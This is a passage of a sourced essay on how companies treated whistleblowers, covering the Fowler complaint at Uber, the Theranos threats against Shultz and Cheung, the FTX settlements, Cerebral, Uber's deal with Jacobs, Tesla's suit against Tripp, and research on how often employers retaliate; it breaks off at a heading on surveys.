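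The overlap between the recommendations and Fowler's account suggests that the investigators heard similar things from other people. But the recommendations don't show what the investigators found, and some would be sensible advice for any company that had grown as fast as Uber. Uber withheld Covington's full report, citing the need to protect employees who had complained, according to CFJC Today's *Uber recommendations show company was ‘out of control’* (2017).

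Neither inquiry publicly established whether HR knew about earlier complaints when it told Fowler this was a first offence, who changed her performance score and why, or whether her manager threatened her. Uber didn't name the people it dismissed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any of them had dealt with her complaints. Pham was still chief technology officer three years later. Protecting complainants is a good reason to withhold names and interviews, but a weaker one to withhold conclusions about Fowler, who had already told her story under her own name.

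### Fowler's report that investigators followed her

Within days of publishing the post, Fowler tweeted that someone was asking people she knew for personal information about her, as research for a smear campaign. She said she didn't know who was responsible. Uber told CNNMoney that the behaviour was wrong and that it was "absolutely not involved" (*Uber*, CNNMoney, 2017).

The next week she tweeted that a law firm other than Holder's was investigating her. Uber replied that the firm, Perkins Coie, was "investigating Susan's claims, not Susan personally", according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber Says It Is Not Investigating Female Former Engineer "Personally"*. That could explain why lawyers questioned her former colleagues, but not some of what she described later.

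Fowler wrote in *I Spoke Out Against Sexual Harassment at Uber*, an extract from her 2020 memoir, that strangers had contacted a neighbour she hadn't seen since she was a teenager. Someone broke into her Facebook account several times and into her sister's. Reporters asked her about a false rumour that Lyft, Uber's main competitor, had paid her to write the post. One afternoon in March 2017 a man followed her from her office, waited outside while she hid in a shop, and followed her again when she came out. She suspected Uber but wrote that she had no concrete evidence at the time.

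Uber did have a record of hiring investigators. In 2016, one allegedly posed as a journalist to gather information about a man suing Kalanick over alleged price-fixing, as Morris reported in *Uber's Investigator Allegedly Impersonated Journalist to Dig Up Dirt On Price-Fixing Accuser* (2016). Another former employee, Morgan Richardson, said that an investigator looking into a leak had entered her apartment without permission, though Uber denied that he went inside. Richard Jacobs, a former Uber security employee, also accused the company of improper surveillance and later settled with it.

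The strongest evidence against Uber's denial came from its next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. Fowler told the Los Angeles Times that when she asked him whether Uber still had investigators following her, he said he had "killed all that crap" (*In ‘Whistleblower,’ Susan Fowler reveals the toll of speaking out against Uber*, 2020). According to her memoir, he also called Uber's use of private investigators "just insane". If she reported his words accurately, Uber had probably hired people to watch her or others like her. His remarks don't show who hacked her accounts or started the rumours.

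### The federal settlement

In December 2019 Uber agreed to create a $4.4 million fund to settle a federal case. According to a notice in the EEOC's *Newsroom*, the case began in 2017 with a Commissioner's Charge, which a commissioner can bring without a complaint from a worker. After an investigation, the agency found reasonable cause to believe that Uber had permitted a culture of sexual harassment and of retaliation against people who complained about it.

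The fund was for women who the EEOC determined had experienced harassment or retaliation at Uber between January 2014 and June 2019, which includes all of Fowler's time there. Uber also agreed to build a system to identify employees with more than one harassment complaint against them and managers who fail to respond to complaints, according to WTVR (2019). An outside monitor was to check on the company for three years.

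This is the closest to an official confirmation of Fowler's account, and unlike Covington's recommendations, it included a conclusion about retaliation. But it concerned the company's culture rather than her particular claims, and no court tested it. Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles Sexual Harassment Claims in $4.4M Deal with EEOC* (2019) reported that Uber entered the agreement voluntarily before any lawsuit. The money was also a small deterrent. CBS's *Uber Pays $4.4 Million To Settle Claims Of Sexual Harassment, Retaliation* (2019) put Uber's revenue at about $42 million a day, so the fund equalled roughly two and a half hours of revenue.

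### Forced arbitration

Fowler might have had trouble bringing her own case to court. Uber's standard contract required arbitration and barred workers from joining a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims. In August 2017, she asked the US Supreme Court to stop employers from imposing such bans.

In *Brief for Susan Fowler as Amicus Curiae*, Fowler (2017) responded to employers who often defend arbitration as cheap and quick. She wrote that arbitrators charge from $300 an hour to $15,000 a day and that the employer usually pays. She argued that companies accept this cost because the arbitration contract also protects them from class actions, and that even 1,000 separate arbitrations would cost Uber far less than losing one class action.

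Her argument fits drivers' wage claims best, since each is usually too small to justify hiring a lawyer. A harassment claim can be large enough to pursue alone, but in a private hearing the worker mainly loses the chance to show a pattern. Uber's HR department had dealt one at a time with the women who reported Fowler's first manager, and told each that hers was the only complaint. Separate private hearings could just as easily have kept the women from learning about each other's complaints.

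In April 2018 Fowler wrote in the New York Times calling for an end to forced arbitration. A month later Uber stopped requiring its US employees, drivers and riders to arbitrate individual claims of sexual harassment or assault, Quartz reported. It also stopped requiring confidentiality in settlements of such claims. But the change did not cover class actions, as lawyers for workers complained in Law360's *Uber's Move Away From Arbitration Falls Short, Attys Say* (2018). Six days after Uber's announcement, the Supreme Court ruled that employers could enforce class-action bans.

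Congress later went further than Uber had by passing the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which President Biden signed in March 2022. The law lets people who allege sexual harassment or assault cancel arbitration clauses and bans on joint lawsuits that they signed before the dispute arose. A judge, not the arbitrator, decides whether the law applies. An estimated 60 million US workers had arbitration clauses at the time (Long and Superville, 2022, *Biden ends forced arbitration for sexual assault, harassment*). Fowler was one of many people who campaigned on the issue, and the wider #MeToo movement probably mattered more than any one campaigner.

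The law overrides contracts signed before it took effect, but only in disputes that arose on or after 3 March 2022, so it does not cover what happened to Fowler in 2016.

The law also doesn't mention retaliation, so a worker might have been able to sue over a manager's messages but not over the bad review that followed her complaint. Appeals courts largely closed this gap in 2026. On 30 September the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that the law frees a worker's entire lawsuit from arbitration, not just the harassment claim. The plaintiff also alleged that her employer had dismissed her to stop her from exercising stock options worth more than $1 million, according to National Law Review's *All or Nothing* (2026). The Sixth and Ninth Circuits had already read the law the same way.

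On 10 November the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled for eight people who said SpaceX had fired them for circulating an open letter about its workplace culture, including alleged sexual harassment. *Lost in SpaceX* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings, explains that a claim of retaliation for opposing harassment can be enough to avoid arbitration. The workers don't first have to show that their harassment claim would survive a motion to dismiss.

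An engineer in Fowler's position today could therefore probably sue over the proposition, the altered review and the threat of dismissal in a single court case. The law does much less for people who report other kinds of wrongdoing. A laboratory worker who signed an arbitration clause and was fired for reporting inaccurate blood tests could not use the law to avoid arbitration unless her case also involved sexual harassment or assault.

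## Legal threats and surveillance against former Theranos staff

After Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung resigned from Theranos, the company's lawyers threatened to sue them for talking to John Carreyrou, a Wall Street Journal reporter who was investigating the company. Theranos also paid private investigators to look into both former employees.

Theranos never filed those lawsuits, but a threat alone can be expensive. A former employee needs a lawyer as soon as the threat arrives, because a careless reply could damage her case, and she cannot ask a judge to dismiss the claims until the company sues. In US courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, so even an employee who is sure to win has to pay for her defense.

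The threat also has to be believable. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, Tyler Shultz recalled that Theranos had once sued a group of former employees and emailed the whole staff about it. He took the email as a warning that the company could sue them too. Smith reported that when Shultz's father found out his son had spoken to the Journal, he asked him whether he knew how much Theranos loved to sue people.

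### The meeting at George Shultz's house

Carreyrou reached Tyler Shultz through LinkedIn. Shultz bought a prepaid phone with cash before calling him back, according to ACFE's *Theranos Whistleblower Risked His Relationship with His Family to Expose Fraud*, an account of a talk Shultz gave to fraud examiners. Theranos still suspected him within about a month. His grandfather George, a Theranos director, told him that Holmes was accusing him of giving trade secrets to Carreyrou's newspaper. His family assured him that the problem would go away if he met the company's lawyers and signed a one-page non-disclosure agreement.

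In May 2015, Tyler Shultz went to his grandfather's house after asking to meet without lawyers. He had planned to admit that he was talking to Carreyrou, but he told Kawasaki that a housemate persuaded him to lie until he knew what Theranos wanted, since he could always tell the truth later. He denied talking to Carreyrou and tried once more, without success, to convince his grandfather that the company was a fraud. Theranos's lawyers, who had been waiting elsewhere in the house, then came into the room.

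The lawyers had brought much more than one page. Shultz remembers a temporary restraining order, a court order and a pledge to name the other whistleblowers. The lawyers also wanted him to sign affidavits. According to Smith, Shultz had to sign papers that amounted to taking back everything he had said, or face a devastating lawsuit.

Only a judge can issue a restraining order, so the one at the house was presumably a draft or a request to a court. A young scientist without a lawyer might easily not have known that.

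The affidavits were probably more dangerous to Shultz. If he had sworn to something false, he would have risked a perjury charge, and Theranos could have shown the Journal that one of its sources had retracted his story. The pledge would have given the lawyers the names of other people to threaten.

Shultz didn't sign. The argument became so heated that his grandfather, George Shultz, told the lawyers to leave. At Holmes's trial, prosecutor Robert Leach said George Shultz had then phoned Holmes and called the visit "one of the worst things I have ever seen anyone do". Liedtke reports in *Elizabeth Holmes gets emotional under fire by prosecutors* that Holmes remembered he was angry but not exactly what he said.

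Shultz still thinks he was right to lie that evening. He told Kawasaki that if he had confessed, the lawyers would have said he had broken his NDA and given away secrets worth billions of dollars, and that he had nobody there to advise him. The lie might have embarrassed him in court, but it gave him time to hire his own lawyers.

Shultz's parents begged him to sign whatever Theranos wanted and move on with his life. They feared the company's money and connections, and they saw no harm in signing. Shultz answered that he had been telling the truth and wanted to keep telling it. He later argued that "Fraud is not a trade secret", a line that Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower* quotes from the Journal.

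Theranos representatives kept pressuring Shultz, telling him that 80% of the Journal's information came from him alone and that he would never get another job once the story appeared. In fact, Carreyrou had other sources, including Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, the former laboratory director. If Shultz had believed the 80% claim, he would have thought that he could stop the story by withdrawing and that he would take all the blame if he didn't. The prediction about his career was also wrong, as other biotech companies offered him jobs after he went public.

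### The letter to Cheung

Theranos reached Shultz through his family, but it sent a stranger to find Cheung. Company representatives had recently questioned Carreyrou about his sources in a tense five-hour meeting, according to Business Insider. Soon afterwards, the stranger waited in a car all day outside Cheung's new workplace to hand her a letter from David Boies, a litigator famous for taking on Microsoft in the 1990s. Bloomberg News' *Elizabeth Holmes' lawyer pokes at whistle-blower, delicately* (2021) reported her testimony that the letter accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming the company.

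Jurors saw the letter, in which Boies's firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, claimed that Cheung had disclosed "trade secrets and other confidential information without authorization", according to Good Morning America's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*.

The address on the letter also frightened Cheung. She had just moved in temporarily with a friend and few people knew she was there, so she realised that someone had been following her, according to a trial report by Prison Professors, a firm that advises criminal defendants. She told jurors that she expected Theranos to sue her. She said in The Stanford Daily's *Theranos whistleblowers reflect on failure of the Silicon Valley 'unicorn'* (2019) that she used a prepaid phone for more than a year.

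Theranos's threatening letter drove Cheung to a lawyer, and on the lawyer's advice she complained to federal health regulators (TheJournal.ie, 2019). *Tearful Theranos Whistleblower Says Boies Threatened Suit* (Atkins, 2022) reported that she cried at Balwani's trial as she recalled writing to the regulators after the threat. She had already taken her concerns to her managers, a director and a journalist, so she might eventually have gone to the regulators without the letter. But the threat, which Theranos made to contain a leak to one newspaper, seems to have hastened her complaint to an agency that could inspect the company's laboratory.

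The firm that wrote to Cheung and Shultz also threatened Rochelle Gibbons, the widow of a Theranos scientist, for talking to a reporter. Its letter to her lawyer said the company did not want to take legal action but would have no other option unless she stopped immediately.

### The investigators

Theranos paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after Cheung and Shultz, according to company financial records made public through Holmes's trial. Prosecutors said the company had hired two firms to help in its efforts against Cheung. Santos reports in *Holmes Trial Update #21* that when prosecutors asked Holmes about this, she replied, "I'm not sure", and that the documents they showed her did not refresh her memory.

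Shultz came to believe that Theranos's investigators were there mainly to scare him. He said they followed him, his family and his legal team, and didn't try hard to hide it. Within two days of one of his meetings with Carreyrou, Theranos's lawyers let him know that they knew about it. Investigators who want to learn whom a person is meeting usually do better if he doesn't realise they are watching. The lawyers may have hoped that he would confess once he knew he had been seen, but telling him would also have been a way to pressure him. A company that suspects a leak can have an honest reason to hire investigators, and following someone along a public street is often legal.

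Once Shultz knew that he was being followed, incidents that he might otherwise have put down to bad luck frightened him. During a wedding, a thief broke into his parents' lawyer's car and stole a briefcase containing notes on the case. Shultz thinks this was very likely a coincidence, but he couldn't be sure at the time, and he didn't know how far Theranos would go. He slept with a knife by his mattress and carried pepper spray. He sometimes lay awake believing that Balwani had sent someone to kill him, though nothing suggests that Balwani planned to hurt him.

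He also couldn't easily talk to anyone about it. His lawyers told him he could speak only to them, his wife or his priest, but he was unmarried and not religious.

### Rosendorff and the documents

Rosendorff faced most of the pressure while he was still at Theranos. He had signed an NDA, which worried him even before anyone threatened to enforce it. Before leaving, he forwarded emails about the laboratory's problems to his private Gmail account. O'Brien reported that Rosendorff testified he wanted to protect himself and was not confident Theranos would preserve the emails if the government investigated.

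Surekha Gangakhedkar, the manager who resigned over the Edison's problems, also took copies of documents because she was scared that things would go badly and that others would blame her. She testified only after the court granted her immunity from prosecution.

Deciding whether to take company emails was difficult for both of them. Without the emails, Rosendorff might have been unable to show that he had objected to results for which he was legally responsible. But taking company records is one of the easiest breaches of an NDA to prove. An employer may struggle to establish what an employee said to a reporter, but its email system records what they forwarded and when.

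Rosendorff consulted a lawyer after he left Theranos and then spoke to Carreyrou off the record. He was the reporter's first source, but the public learned this only when he testified in 2021.

### The cost to each side

Shultz told the Journal that he and his parents had spent more than $400,000 on legal fees by November 2016. In later interviews he put the total at around $500,000. Some of the money may have gone on work that Theranos's threats did not directly cause, because his parents had a separate lawyer and by that November he was also cooperating with a federal investigation. His parents told him they would sell their house to pay the bills but pleaded with him not to make them do it. In the end they kept the house.

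Suppose a new laboratory worker earns $50,000 a year before tax. This is an assumed salary, not a record of what Theranos paid. The company had raised more than $700 million from investors, so the same sums weighed very differently on each side:

| Expense | Worker earning $50,000 a year | Theranos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $400,000 in legal fees | 8 years' pay | about 0.06% of the money it had raised |
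| $150,000 for investigators | 3 years' pay | about 0.02% of the money it had raised |

If the worker saved a tenth of her pay, she would need eighty years to cover the family's legal bill. About $29 is 0.06% of her yearly salary. The comparison is rough because Theranos had already spent some of its money by 2015, and its legal costs may have been much higher than the family's. But even ten times the family's bill would have been well under 1% of what Theranos had raised.

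Boies's firm agreed to take half its fees from Theranos in shares, and its stake was worth about $7 million at the company's peak, according to Stewart (2021), in *USA v. Holmes*. Boies also joined the board. He defended the arrangement by saying that anything that encourages a lawyer to put the client first is good for the client. That may be true, but the firm also stood to lose money if the people it was threatening turned out to be right.

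In *Interview with Theranos Whistleblower and Biotech CEO, Tyler Shultz* (Oldridge, 2021), Shultz said he was certain he was right but still felt crushed because Theranos could outspend him. He thought someone without his advantages would have had no chance. That goes a bit too far, since Cheung also held out and had no former Secretary of State in her family. But Shultz could keep refusing as long as he did because his parents had a house to sell. He also applied for an SEC whistleblower award, and about a decade later he still didn't know whether he would ever receive one.

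### The trade-secret defence

Holmes testified that she had been worried about protecting trade secrets. She acknowledged using lawyers against Cheung and Shultz but did not concede that she or the company had retaliated. The prosecutors' *Answering Brief* (2023), filed when Holmes appealed, has a section titled "Holmes Retaliated and Minimized as the Truth Was Revealed".

Her explanation had some basis. Theranos had employees sign an NDA when they joined, and it had adapted other manufacturers' machines to work with small samples, and a competitor might have wanted to copy those changes. When the company first suspected a leak, it couldn't know exactly what its former staff had handed over, and some of them did have internal documents.

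But Shultz and Cheung had mostly reported failed quality-control checks, deleted readings and tests run on conventional machines. Keeping these facts secret was worth a lot to Theranos, which investors valued at $9 billion at its peak, because it kept investors and customers from learning that the tests were unreliable. A trade secret is normally valuable because a competitor could use it, and no competitor could build a better analyser just by learning that the Edison failed a quarter of its checks.

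Failures can be real trade secrets. If a company spends years finding out which designs don't work, a rival that learns what it found can skip those years. But the rival would need to know what Theranos had tried and why it failed, whereas a patient only needs to know that a test result may be wrong. Similarly, Theranos had a much better claim to secrecy over how it modified other companies' machines than over the fact that it used them.

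Shultz described the Edison as a pipette on a robotic arm, assembled from parts that anyone could buy. In NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022), he said it did nothing he couldn't do by hand with a pipette. His account makes the talk of secrets worth billions hard to take seriously, though an unusual combination of ordinary parts can still be a trade secret.

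The accusations that Cheung had defamed Theranos and revealed its trade secrets were also hard to apply to the same statement, because a statement must be false to be defamatory and true to reveal a trade secret. A company could make the two claims about different statements. But if Theranos objected to her description of the failure rates, it could hardly argue that the figures were both false and valuable secrets.

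Theranos wanted Shultz to take back his claims and name other people. A company mainly worried about its designs could instead have asked him to return any documents and keep specific technical details to himself, though whether an NDA can lawfully stop someone from reporting a danger to patients is a separate question. Names might have helped Theranos stop further leaks, but a retraction wouldn't have made any design secret again. Shultz thought the company only wanted him to stop being a source and wasn't trying to persuade him that its technology worked.

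Theranos had not properly checked whether the complaints were true when Boies's firm threatened the sources. Boies asked Holmes to have an independent party verify the technology only months later, after the Journal's first article appeared in October 2015, and the company had made no progress on this by the start of 2016.

### What the threats achieved

Theranos succeeded in isolating Tyler Shultz. He refused to sign anything, but on his lawyers' advice he stopped talking to almost everyone about what was happening. His grandfather, George Shultz, was furious about the lawyers' visit but still did not side with Tyler. For about a year and a half the two rarely saw each other and communicated mainly through lawyers. Holmes attended George's 95th birthday celebration in December 2015, but Tyler did not.

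The threats were mainly meant to stop the story, and they failed. Neither Shultz nor Cheung withdrew. Carreyrou told NPR that he could not have broken the story without them and Rosendorff, and that it was "absolutely critical" to have Shultz and Cheung corroborate what he had heard. Theranos was also pressuring the Journal, whose editors would have had a harder decision if Shultz or Cheung had recanted.

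The campaign later hurt Holmes as well. Prosecutors could show jurors the letter to Cheung and question Holmes about the investigators. An honest belief in the tests might explain one angry letter, but it less easily explains spending $150,000 to investigate two junior former employees before arranging an independent check of the machines. Holmes said of Cheung, "I sure as hell wish we had treated her differently and listened to her", according to *Elizabeth Holmes concedes mistakes—to a point* (Carpenter, 2021). She also called the company's handling of the Journal's investigation a disaster.

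It's much harder to tell how many other people the threats silenced. Shultz and Cheung became famous because they kept going. A former employee who received a similar letter, signed what the lawyers wanted and never spoke again would probably not appear in any trial record or newspaper. When people asked Shultz at twenty-six whether he would speak out again, he said "No way". By the time he was thirty-two, a judge had sentenced Holmes to prison, the threats had stopped, and Shultz had changed his mind.

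## Dismissals and paid silence at other startups, and how common retaliation is

People who accept a payment from their employer and then stay silent seldom leave a public trace. Cases at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX are an exception, because outside lawyers searched its files after it went bankrupt in November 2022. Its executives had misused customers' money, and a jury later convicted the founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

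### Payments to whistleblowers at FTX

FTX kept no record of employees' complaints, so lawyers from Quinn Emanuel read all of its severance agreements and looked into the circumstances behind them. Cleary (2024) told the bankruptcy court in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that the firm had identified settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers. The firm concluded that FTX's own lawyers had paid to settle these complaints without properly investigating them.

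Cleary does not name the six insiders. The seventh person was an outside lawyer who had sued FTX on behalf of another company. Alameda, which appears in the table, was Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

| Person | Complaint | What FTX did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower-1, employee of the US exchange | Market manipulation and insider trading | Paid $1.8 million |
| Whistleblower-2, lawyer at Alameda | Handling customers' money without a licence | Dismissed the lawyer, then paid $2 million |
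| Whistleblower-3, compliance employee | Weak controls against money laundering | Dismissed the employee and paid about three years' salary |
| Whistleblower-4, executive of the US exchange | Misleading regulators and investors | Agreed to a settlement worth more than $16 million |
| Whistleblower-5 | Mixing of customers' funds, market manipulation | Tried to settle, and did so after the bankruptcy |
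| Whistleblower-6 | Market manipulation, hiding a relationship with Alameda | Offered $200,000, but went bankrupt first |
| Pavel Pogodin, outside lawyer | Money laundering and market manipulation | Paid more than $3 million to end the suit and hire him |

Whistleblower-1 had worked at FTX for less than two months, and the settlement was worth nine years of their $200,000 salary. FTX also hired Whistleblower-1's lawyer for five years at more than $200,000 a month, which would have cost over $12 million if FTX had survived. By the time FTX went bankrupt, the lawyer's firm had produced one three-page memorandum, signed by someone who wasn't a lawyer. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Pogodin did any legal work for FTX. Lawyers generally can't sue their own clients, so hiring these two lawyers made it harder for them to bring another complaint against FTX.

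Companies often settle weak claims because fighting them in court would cost more. FTX was also careless with money. It paid six other departing employees between $885,000 and nearly $12 million each, though they had apparently made no similar allegations. But about 73% of its termination agreements with people who weren't known whistleblowers were for less than $100,000, so Whistleblower-1 received far more than a typical departing employee.

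The lack of any investigation is more damning than the size of the payments. Whistleblower-5 alleged that FTX was mixing customers' funds, which turned out to be central to the fraud. Whistleblower-4 set out concerns in a letter to Bankman-Fried and two others. One of them, the company lawyer Daniel Friedberg, replied that the executive should not have written it and suggested apologizing to Bankman-Fried. The managers who took over FTX in bankruptcy later sued Friedberg, partly over the whistleblower settlements, and the case was still pending when Cleary reported.

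Brett Harrison, a former executive of the US exchange, responded to the report by denying that FTX had paid him $16 million or that he had signed a settlement. He said he had kept part of his equity and that his exit agreement had standard non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms, according to CryptoPotato's *FTX Paid $25M to Whistleblowers Before Collapse, Reveals Examiner’s Report*. If he and Cleary were describing the same agreement, much of the $16 million may have been the estimated value of shares in a company that went bankrupt about two months later.

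A generous payment is not in itself retaliation, since it leaves the employee better off, though it harms the customers who never hear the warning. But Friedberg also dismissed Whistleblower-2, a lawyer, after they raised concerns. Whistleblower-5's dismissal is harder to judge, because an employee can be right about a fraud and still have given the company a good reason to fire them. Two law firms later concluded that FTX had fired Whistleblower-5 for inappropriate conduct, though one of them took that position in mediation on FTX's behalf.

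### Cerebral and Matthew Truebe

Cerebral, an online mental health company, dismissed Matthew Truebe, its vice president for product and engineering, in February 2022, a day before a quarter of his stock options were due to vest. He had worked there for a year. On the usual vesting schedule, leaving a day early meant he kept none of his options.

Truebe sued that April. According to Olsen's *Former Cerebral VP alleges unsafe prescribing practices in lawsuit*, Truebe said he had reported finding about 2,000 duplicate shipping addresses among Cerebral's patients, which suggested that some people were opening extra accounts to get more medication. He alleged that the chief executive called this his "lowest priority" and told him to spend none of his technology resources on compliance. He also alleged that the chief medical officer wanted to prescribe stimulants to 100% of patients with attention-deficit/hyperactivity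 disorder (ADHD), because patients on stimulants were more likely to keep subscribing.

According to Truebe, Cerebral then asked him to sign an amendment to his offer letter that halved his options and added a non-disparagement clause. He refused, and the company fired him. Cerebral said his claims had no merit but would not discuss them in detail.

In November 2024 Cerebral admitted much of what he had reported. To avoid prosecution, it signed an agreement with the US Department of Justice (2024) in which it accepted that employees had told senior managers about more than 2,000 duplicate addresses, and that it had not fully dealt with duplicate accounts until at least early 2022. At least one patient had obtained stimulants from several Cerebral clinicians after the company had flagged the patient for misusing them, according to the department's *Telehealth Company Cerebral Agrees to Pay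 Over $3.6 Million*.

Cerebral also admitted to the stimulant target. In November 2021 about 53% of its patients whose only diagnosis was ADHD were taking a stimulant, and managers planned to raise this to "near 100%". They emailed more than 500 clinicians, asking them to look again at patients who weren't on one. Managers estimated that in one month these emails led clinicians to medicate 240 patients who would otherwise not have received a prescription.

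The target was somewhat narrower than Truebe's lawsuit suggested, because it applied only to people with ADHD, whom doctors generally treat with stimulants first. But Cerebral had set it after finding that patients on controlled drugs stayed subscribed longer, and some of its clinicians had warned that patients were seeking drugs they might not need.

The agreement does not show why Cerebral fired Truebe. The date looks suspicious, but any company that wants to save equity has a reason to dismiss a weak manager just before the first anniversary, even one who has reported nothing. The amendment is better evidence of retaliation if Truebe's account of it is accurate, because Cerebral was trying to use one document both to cut his pay and to restrict what he could say about the company. Cerebral dismissed its chief executive three weeks after the lawsuit, though by then it was also facing criticism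 in the press.

### Uber's settlement with Richard Jacobs

Richard Jacobs, who accused Uber of improper surveillance, is a much less flattering example of a whistleblower. A former military intelligence officer, he joined Uber in March 2016 to manage a team that analysed threats and competitors. In May 2017 his lawyer, Clayton Halunen, sent Uber a 37-page letter accusing the company of hacking, bribery, stealing competitors' secrets, destroying evidence and punishing Jacobs for objecting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California included the letter in its *Order and Public Refiling of Dkt. No. 2307-2* (2017).

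According to Halunen, Jacobs first objected in June 2016 and kept objecting repeatedly over the next several months. In February 2017 his manager, Mat Henley, rated him below expectations without warning and moved his whole team under a colleague, Nick Gicinto. Henley then announced the change at a meeting of at least thirty people, saying that Jacobs "takes the hit here". When Jacobs joined, he was offered an annual bonus of up to $270,000 in shares. After the demotion he got $12,000, including $2,400 in cash.

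Henley gave a different account to the New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald republished in 2021. He said he had demoted Jacobs because Jacobs and other employees kept clashing. In April 2017 he heard that Jacobs was sending confidential documents to his personal email and decided to fire him. Human resources scheduled a meeting, and Jacobs then emailed his resignation and his accusations to Uber's top executives.

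That sequence makes the resignation email look partly defensive, but it doesn't explain the bad review two months earlier. Halunen wrote that Henley had criticised Jacobs in that review for not doing enough to "protect information from discovery", the process by which opponents in a lawsuit obtain documents. If Henley did write that, he marked Jacobs down for one of the things Jacobs had objected to.

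Uber paid Jacobs $4.5 million, about 35 times his base salary, and paid Halunen another $3 million. Fortune (2017) reported that, in return, Jacobs dropped his claims, cooperated with Uber's investigation and agreed not to disparage the company publicly. He also got a one-year contract to help Uber "root out bad behavior", according to Infosecurity Magazine. Angela Padilla, an Uber lawyer, testified that the company had regarded the letter as attempted extortion.

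The accusations became public only because Waymo, a self-driving car company that began at Google, was suing Uber for stealing its trade secrets. Federal prosecutors told the judge, William Alsup, about Jacobs's letter shortly before the trial, which he then postponed. Transport Topics' *Uber’s Well-Paid ‘Whistle Blower’ Slammed by In-House Lawyer* reported that Alsup said the jury would hear about Halunen's fee if it turned out to be a "payoff to be quiet". A court-appointed expert later concluded that Uber should have given Waymo the letter, though not the settlement, according to Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017).

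Unlike FTX, Uber passed the complaint to its compliance staff and hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate. Uber never published the findings. Members of the team told the New York Times that Uber had said the investigation cleared them.

Jacobs began to retreat from the letter as soon as he testified. He said he had had little time to review it before Halunen sent it, and that he had not thought his colleagues' work was "patently illegal", though he found it invasive and overly aggressive. Four of those colleagues sued him for libel, and they settled in June 2021 (Berg, 2021, *Ex-Uber Colleagues Settle Libel Suit Over Bombshell Claims*). When they settled, he apologised and wrote to them that he had never meant to suggest they broke the law. The New York Times reported that his most damaging allegations of illegal activity were untrue.

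Jacobs had money at stake both when his lawyer wrote the accusations, to obtain a settlement, and when he signed the apology, to end a lawsuit. Uber's next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged that staff had often used encrypted messaging apps and told them to stop using them for business, according to BloombergQuint's *Four of the Most Explosive Claims Against Uber in Ex-Employee's Letter* (2017). The team also told the New York Times that it had arranged for the chief executive of Uber's Chinese rival to be followed, and that a contractor had recorded her colleagues in a hotel lobby. So the spying was real, but Jacobs and his lawyer could not back up the most serious crimes they had described.

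Those exaggerations hurt the four men, who resigned from Uber as the scandal grew. Years later, relatives and potential employers were still asking them about it. They probably had less power over Uber's conduct than the executives who wanted the information.

Uber could have retaliated against Jacobs even if he was wrong about the law. The California statute that Halunen cited protects employees who reasonably believe that what they report is illegal. No court decided whether Jacobs's belief was reasonable, because Uber settled.

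### Tesla's lawsuit against Martin Tripp

Theranos only threatened to sue its former staff, but the carmaker Tesla did sue, and won. Tesla was no longer a startup by then, since its shares had traded on a stock exchange for years.

Martin Tripp, a process technician at Tesla's Nevada factory, alleged that the company was wasting a "jaw-dropping" amount of raw material as it increased production of the Model 3, according to GigaLaw's *Accused Tesla Hacker Ordered to Pay $400,000 to Former Employer* (2020). He also told reporters about production delays. In June 2018 Tesla fired him and then sued him. Autoblog (2020) reported that the company accused him of writing software to hack into its manufacturing system, stealing trade secrets and making false claims to reporters. Tripp called himself a whistleblower and countersued for defamation, but the judge dismissed his claim.

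In November 2020 Tripp agreed to pay Tesla $400,000. He admitted to breaking trade-secret law and his confidentiality agreements, and agreed to pay another $25,000 because he had continued to reveal information, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ex-Tesla worker, Musk end feud with US$400,000 settlement* (2020). Both sides agreed not to disparage each other. Tripp also accepted a court order barring him from discussing his employment at Tesla, according to Law360's *Ex Worker To Pay 400K To End Tesla Saboteur Feud* (2020).

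Tesla had a better case against Tripp than Theranos had against its whistleblowers. Production volumes and scrap rates could be useful to a competitor, and Tripp went to journalists before he took his concerns about production figures, scrap and battery cells to the SEC. He did that in July 2018, after Tesla had fired and sued him. Waste and missed targets are also less urgent than a wrong blood test, although faulty battery cells could endanger drivers. Tripp's later admission concerned how he had handled Tesla's information and did not establish that he was wrong about the waste. The order against discussing his job made it harder for him to argue that point.

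Tripp also acknowledged that a short-seller of Tesla's shares had funded his counterclaims, according to Law Commentary's *Former Tesla employee to pay $400,000 to end lawsuit*. He said the money went straight to his lawyers for litigation expenses, and that they had told him not to disclose it. Taking money from someone who profits when the share price falls casts some doubt on his claim to be acting in the public interest, but it doesn't prove that he wanted to lower the price when he first spoke to reporters. An employee of a private company would be unlikely to get this kind of help, because outsiders can't easily bet against shares that aren't publicly traded. Tyler Shultz, for example, needed his parents to pay his lawyers.

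### How often employees expose fraud, and what happens to them

Individual cases can't show how often employers retaliate. The best-known attempt to measure the harm people suffer for exposing corporate fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), published in the Journal of Finance in 2010. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found the cases through lawsuits in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them, then identified who first exposed each fraud.

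Employees made 17% of the detections, more than any other group, according to a summary by Whistleblowers Blog. Short-sellers made 14.5%, financial analysts 13.8% and the SEC 6.6%. Employees led even though most of them had much less financial reason to look for fraud than short-sellers did.

In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly changed. The percentage comes from a small group, since 17% of 216 is about 37 people and some of them stayed anonymous. It also combines quite different outcomes, so Jacobs's demotion would count the same as Truebe's dismissal, even though Jacobs kept a salary.

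Rewards can offset some of these losses. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Morse concluded that this gave employees a strong incentive to come forward. The law would not have helped most of the people at FTX, because their complaints concerned customers, investors and markets rather than government spending.

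### Surveys of retaliation

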